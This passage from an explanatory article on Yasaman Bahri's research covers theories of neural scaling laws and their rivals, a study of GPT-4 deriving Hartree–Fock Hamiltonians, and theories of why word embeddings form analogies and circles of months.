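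The central prediction of the manifold argument held up less well on real images. When the researchers estimated the intrinsic dimension, d, from distances between neighbouring data points and compared it with the measured exponents, they found the relationship "less clear". The theory therefore has quantitative support when the experimenter sets d, but much weaker support when d has to be measured. It is also hard to use in practice, because the relevant manifold is formed by a trained network's internal representations. Someone has to train a network before they can estimate d and predict how such networks will scale.

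### Revisions and rival explanations

Some later work keeps the theory but narrows or corrects it. Atanasov and colleagues stressed that variance-limited and resolution-limited scaling are "*not* different scaling regimes". The names describe what the experimenter varies, so a network with many more parameters than examples shows both at once. Its loss follows a resolution-limited law as the data grows and a variance-limited law as the parameters grow.

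Their analysis of linear models with random features also led to a more substantial correction by showing that randomness in a finite set of features can slow the gains from more data, even when the parameters far outnumber the examples. A developer who extrapolates a data scaling law from small datasets could therefore overestimate those gains well before the number of examples reaches the number of parameters.

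The width exponent can also depend on training time. In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), Bordelon and colleagues found that the gap to the infinite-width limit shrinks as 1/width early in training, but later as a different power of the width that depends on the architecture and the task. They showed such late exponents in networks trained on images and on Wikipedia text. This is compatible with the 2021 experiments, which stopped early, but it means that the width exponent of 1 does not always hold throughout training.

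The exponents may not depend on the data alone, either. The leading hypothesis is still that scaling laws reflect statistical structure in the data, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), a review for physicists. But the review adds that exponents can depend on how researchers preprocess the data and on whether the network learns features. In the 2021 paper, trained features scaled noticeably better than random ones, which is a sign that feature learning matters.

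Other results point to a different mechanism. In *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, Liu and Tegmark trained networks on the one-dimensional problem y = x². The formula 4/d gives an exponent of 4 for this problem, but they measured 1. They traced this to averaging over "lottery tickets", small subnetworks that each solve the problem approximately. A wider network contains more of them, which reduces the error.

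Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues found signs of averaging across the layers of large language models in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026). If each of ℓ layers makes a similar correction with an independent error, the combined error falls as 1/√ℓ and the loss as 1/ℓ. The researchers cite the 2021 theory for this kind of argument and thank Bahri for discussions. They fitted separate exponents of 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for data to about 200 measurements reconstructed from Chinchilla, a family of DeepMind language models.

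This explanation extends the averaging part of Bahri's theory but offers an alternative to the manifold part. If the loss falls as one over width and one over depth, and developers increase both in proportion, it falls as the inverse cube root of the number of parameters. The resulting exponent of 1/3 is close to the 0.34 measured for Chinchilla and does not depend on the dimension of the data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they proposed their formula without deriving it, and that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

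Their fit also shows how uncertain an inferred dimension can be. Its data exponent of 0.30 corresponds to about 13 dimensions, while the exponents from 2020 correspond to more than 40. One difference is that the newer formula includes a constant for the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. Omitting this constant makes the measured exponent smaller and the apparent dimension larger.

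*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers the clearest rival explanation, which does not rely on a smooth manifold. In this model, a network acquires discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, starting with those it needs most often. If the frequency of the i-th skill is proportional to 1/i^(1+a), the loss after learning n skills falls as n^(−a). The kernel calculation uses the same sum, with patterns in place of skills, so a power law in the loss is not enough to distinguish the two accounts. They differ in how they describe learning, because separate skills would allow an ability to appear suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly.

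*Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* (2024) proposes a single model of data that yields both pictures. It uses percolation theory, the physics of how randomly connected points join into clusters. Depending on the connections, the data form either one dominant low-dimensional manifold or many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. The supporting experiments used toy datasets, and the paper left quantitative predictions of language model scaling as a goal for later work.

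### Forecasting and AI safety

Researchers have used the classification to diagnose what limits a model. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports exponents of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data in a family of chemistry models. It interprets these to mean that the models are already wide enough and that data is the main bottleneck.

Bahri and colleagues wrote that known exponents let developers estimate what they will gain from more data, parameters and computing power, although a constant-factor improvement may require orders of magnitude more of each. They suggested that one could therefore reserve the term "truly non-trivial" for progress "modulo scale", meaning improvements that do not simply extrapolate existing trends. They added that the right combination of methods and data might produce new behaviour at larger scales, citing GPT-3, a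 2020 language model that could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

AI safety researchers were also interested in forecasting what larger models will do. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research on making AI systems behave as intended, summarized the preprint and noted that developers typically train networks in the resolution-limited setting. Anwar and colleagues (2024) adopted the paper's terms in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a research agenda that lists the causes of scaling laws among its open problems. They judged the variance-limited case, which theorists understand best, to be "of limited relevance" while developers keep increasing both data and parameters, but noted that it could matter more if training data runs short.

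## Language models and physics at Google DeepMind, 2023–2026

In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, its London AI subsidiary, to form Google DeepMind, and Bahri stayed on at the new lab. She says on her website that she studies the principles behind neural networks and AI, and uses ideas from AI to study the physics of materials. Both lines of research have involved language models since the merger.

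Part of the theoretical work now falls under the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, which the Simons Foundation launched in 2025 with up to $2 million a year for four years. Its director is Surya Ganguli, one of Bahri's co-authors on the 2020 review for physicists. The foundation lists 16 principal investigators under him, including Bahri, Yann LeCun and Matthieu Wyart, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University. The speaker biography in SLAC's *Emergent science at edge of physics and artificial intelligence* describes Bahri as an affiliate, but a funding note in her 2026 paper with Wyart matches the foundation's list. The list gives her affiliation as the University of Maryland, College Park, where the next person listed works, but her website and the 2026 paper give it as Google DeepMind.

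### GPT-4 and the Hartree–Fock method

In *Quantum Many-Body Physics Calculations with Large Language Models*, Pan, Mudur and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could do the kind of calculations Bahri had learned as a doctoral student. The Hartree–Fock method makes the equations for a solid manageable by replacing the repulsions between individual electrons with an average field that all the electrons produce and that acts on each of them. Before a computer can solve for that field, a physicist has to derive a simplified formula for the energy, the Hartree–Fock Hamiltonian. The derivation can take several pages of algebra, and learning to do it reliably takes years of study.

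The team chose 15 papers from the previous decade that used the method. They broke the derivation into a series of prompts, like instructions for a beginning graduate student. The prompts asked the model to write down the energy of the free electrons and of their interactions, convert positions to momenta, replace products of four operators with averages times products of two, simplify, and use the symmetries of the material to organize what remained. The team gave these prompts to mid-2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Haining Pan, a physicist at Cornell University, marked each answer 0, 50 or 100 on four criteria: whether it followed the instructions, used sound mathematics, was consistent with the laws of physics, and reached the correct result.

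GPT-4 averaged 87.5. It reached the correct Hamiltonian for 13 of the papers and made minor errors on the other two. But the researchers checked every answer, and corrected it where necessary, before sending the next prompt. These checks matter in a long calculation because a model that got each of 11 steps right nine times out of ten would complete all of them without a mistake only 31% of the time. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 could carry out a plan that experts had written and supervised, but not that it could do the calculation alone.

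GPT-4 was also less reliable at preparing the prompts, which had more than 76 blanks to fill in for each paper. Bahri and Pan marked its attempts to fill them in from excerpts. It identified facts about the physical system and explicit notation well, but struggled with conventions that physicists leave unwritten. On one step, its average score was 44, which rose to 80 when the prompt included a worked example.

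GPT-4 had probably seen some of the papers in training, so the researchers looked for signs of memorization. It scored no lower on papers that appeared after its training data ended in September 2021, or on intermediate results that the papers did not print. The researchers acknowledged that this evidence is indirect, but it counts against simple copying.

The study appeared in *Communications Physics* in 2025. Bahri also co-authored CURIE, a benchmark published that year with eight tasks based on about 250 papers from six scientific fields. By late 2026, AI systems had gone well beyond the study's guided calculations and were proving new theorems in mathematical physics.

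### What word embeddings learn

In her theoretical papers from this period, Bahri studies why the numbers inside language models form regular geometric patterns. Such patterns already appear in word2vec, a method Google researchers published in 2013 that only learns word embeddings. It goes through a large text and makes the embeddings of words that occur near each other more alike, and those of randomly paired words less alike. Arithmetic on the resulting embeddings can complete analogies. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a list of numbers close to the embedding of "queen", although word2vec is not explicitly trained to produce this result.

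Word2vec also let Bahri study feature learning, which the standard infinite-width limit leaves out, because the embeddings are the only thing that training changes.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out what a close approximation of word2vec learns. Dhruva Karkada, of UC Berkeley, led the work, and Bahri was a co-author. The theory starts from a table with one row and one column for every word. If P_i is the frequency of word i, and P_ij is the frequency with which words i and j occur near each other, the entry for the pair is

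M_ij = 2 (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (P_ij + P_i P_j)

The entry is 0 if the two words occur together as often as chance would suggest, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do. A more common measure, the logarithm of P_ij / (P_i P_j), gives similar values for most pairs, such as 1.1 instead of 1 for words that occur together three times as often as chance would suggest. But it gives minus infinity for pairs that never occur together, so fitting a model to it gives too much weight to rare combinations.

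Karkada and colleagues replaced the word2vec loss with an approximation that is accurate for small embeddings, and chose convenient weights for the word pairs. Apart from constants, the loss then becomes

Σ (w_i · w_j − M_ij)²

where w_i is the embedding of word i and the sum runs over all pairs. The embeddings cannot reproduce the whole table, because they have far fewer dimensions than there are words. The best they can do is to keep the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is a pattern across the vocabulary, with one number for every word, and it supplies one coordinate of the embeddings after multiplication by the square root of its eigenvalue.

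Training picks up these patterns one at a time if the embeddings start very small. A pattern with eigenvalue λ and initial strength s emerges after a time of about

(1/λ) ln(λ/s)

When s is one millionth, a pattern with eigenvalue 10 appears after 1.6 units of time, and one with eigenvalue 1 appears after 13.8. Each pattern stays negligible for a long time and then grows quickly, so the loss falls in steps. In the lazy networks of Bahri's earlier work, by contrast, every part of the error begins to shrink as soon as training starts.

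When the researchers trained the simplified model on 2 billion tokens from Wikipedia, each of the strongest patterns corresponded to a recognizable topic. The model also closely resembled word2vec in how its training progressed, what it learned and how it scored on standard tests. This resemblance is the main evidence that the theory applies to word2vec itself, because the proof depends on the special weights. With arbitrary weights, even finding the best embeddings is a problem with no known efficient solution.

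### Why "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen"

If embeddings come from the table of co-occurrences, analogies should too. Daniel Korchinski, a physicist at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), proposed a simple model of the table with Karkada, Bahri and Wyart in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025). They treat a word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not, and male or female, an approach borrowed from psychology experiments in which people describe words by their features. Each attribute independently makes two words more likely to occur together if they share it, and less likely if they differ.

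Suppose that agreeing on royalty multiplies two words' chance of occurring together by 1.5 and disagreeing multiplies it by 0.5, and that the factors for gender are 1.2 and 0.8. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty and differ on gender, so they occur together 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as often as chance would suggest. "King" and "woman" differ on both, so their figure is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, with a separate term for each attribute. Every attribute then has its own coordinate in the embedding, and the coordinate takes one of two opposite values:

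| Word | Royalty coordinate | Gender coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| king | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| man | −0.74 | 0.45 |
| woman | −0.74 | −0.45 |
| queen | 0.74 | −0.45 |

"King" minus "man" plus "woman" gives 0.74 + 0.74 − 0.74 = 0.74 for royalty and 0.45 − 0.45 − 0.45 = −0.45 for gender, which are exactly the values for "queen".

Without the logarithm, the embeddings have an extra coordinate for the combination of royalty and gender. In this example, that coordinate is 0.32 for "king" and "woman", and −0.32 for "man" and "queen". The same arithmetic now gives 0.95, far from the value for "queen". Such combined coordinates usually have small eigenvalues, so they cause errors only when the embeddings have many dimensions.

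This agrees with what Korchinski and colleagues measured on Wikipedia, using a standard set of 19,544 analogies. Embeddings from the logarithm of the table completed more analogies than embeddings from the raw table, and their accuracy levelled off as the number of dimensions grew. The model also explains an odd earlier finding, that analogies still work when researchers remove the relevant word pairs from the data. Many other words share the same attributes, which keeps the coordinates stable. In simulations, the analogies also held despite random noise and the loss of most of the vocabulary.

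Independence between attributes is a strong assumption for real language, though the tests with noise suggest that it need not hold exactly. The model also covers only attributes with distinct categories, not ones such as month or place, which lie on a continuous scale and which language models represent with curves.

### Why the months form a circle

Other researchers had found that large language models arrange the months in a circle, and that a city's latitude and longitude can be recovered from a model's internal representation of the city with a simple formula. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explained both findings with a single principle. Bahri and Wyart were again co-authors, along with Andres Nava of Johns Hopkins. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

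The principle is that how often two months appear together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. January and March should appear together about as often as June and August, by this measure. In a table of these values for all 12 months, each row is then the row above shifted by one place. Sine and cosine waves are the eigenvectors of any such table, because a shifted wave is still a wave of the same frequency. The same mathematics describes the vibrations of a ring of identical masses joined by springs.

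To predict the shape, the researchers needed to know how fast co-occurrence falls with distance in time. In Wikipedia the fall is roughly exponential. Let x run from −1 to 1 over the year, and let σ be the distance over which the excess falls by a factor of about 2.7. The coordinates of a month are then proportional to

a₁ cos(πx), a₁ sin(πx), a₂ cos(2πx), a₂ sin(2πx), …

with amplitudes

a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

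In the limit of many evenly spaced words, if σ is 1 (half a year), the first wave has an amplitude of √(2/10.87) = 0.43 and the second √(2/40.48) = 0.22, both multiplied by a common factor. The first two coordinates trace a circle. The next two complete two cycles a year at about half the amplitude, which bends the circle into a saddle. The paper calls the resulting pictures "Calendar Pringles".

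Historical years do not repeat, so they form an open curve with ripples. In the Wikipedia embeddings, this curve has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that those years break the symmetry. For US states, distance on the map takes the place of time, and the strongest patterns vary slowly across the country.

The slow waves also explain why simple formulas can recover dates and places. A weighted sum of a few waves approximates a straight line, and adding more waves improves the approximation. The theory predicts that the squared error falls as one over the number of coordinates for calendar years, but only as one over the square root of that number for map positions. Halving the squared error for map positions therefore takes four times as many coordinates.

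The researchers found the predicted shapes in embeddings of 25,000 words from Wikipedia and in the internal representations of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters. "May" was out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when they calculated the axes of the plot. In Gemma, when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, its representation moved towards its proper place on the circle through successive layers.

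### A circle without the months' own statistics

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle came only from how often months occur with each other. They set every month-to-month entry in the table to zero, the value for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and calculated embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, so the circle does not depend only on those entries. The paper's introduction mentions removing sentences, but this experiment edited the table, not the text.

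The information survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" more often with "August". Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months in a smaller table, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. The circle is a collective effect, like magnetism in iron. The mathematics is the same as for analogies. The eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow with the number of seasonal words, and pairs of months account for only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, too few to disturb a pattern that so many words share.

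The theory predicted the frequencies of the waves and their relative amplitudes well, but usually not the overall scale. The researchers attribute the error in scale to their assumption that the table has no negative eigenvalues, when the real table has about as many negative as positive ones. They also note that their derivation covers word embeddings, not large language models, which can adjust a word's representation to its context. For Gemma, the evidence is therefore that the predicted and observed shapes match, but the theory does not explain how training produces them. The theory also does not yet cover the geometric patterns formed by hierarchies of concepts, such as animals and their species.

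### The case for a physics of AI

In the SLAC abstract, Bahri writes that the success of modern AI "has far outpaced our understanding" of the principles behind it. She adds that how networks learn representations also matters to other sciences, because data-driven methods are becoming part of their work. She cites the geometry that follows from symmetry as a recent example of what physics can contribute.

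Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make the argument at greater length in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. The 14 authors include Karkada, Arthur Jacot, who introduced the neural tangent kernel, and Eric Michaud, who proposed the quantization model of scaling, but not Bahri. The group calls the emerging theory "learning mechanics". Physicists often have to infer the equations of a complicated system from observations, whereas the equations of a neural network are known and researchers can record every weight at every step of training. The remaining difficulty is the number of interacting parts. The group also argues for the project on safety grounds, because governments will struggle to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe. Bahri's abstract gives only scientific reasons and does not discuss AI risk, timelines or governance.

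Simon and colleagues agree that a full theory will take considerable time, but argue that partial theories are already useful, even if theorists understand only objects far simpler than a modern language model. Their examples include the work that grew out of Yang and Hu's infinite-width limit with feature learning. Developers use it to scale the learning rate with width, so they can tune a small model and reuse the settings on a large one. Simon and colleagues concede that the theory does not fully explain why this works so well at practical sizes.

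They also consider whether AI might work out the theory before people do. They think breakthroughs are more likely to come from human experts working with AI, though this forecast looks less secure as AI systems prove more theorems without close guidance. They add that, whoever makes the discoveries, people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand themselves.
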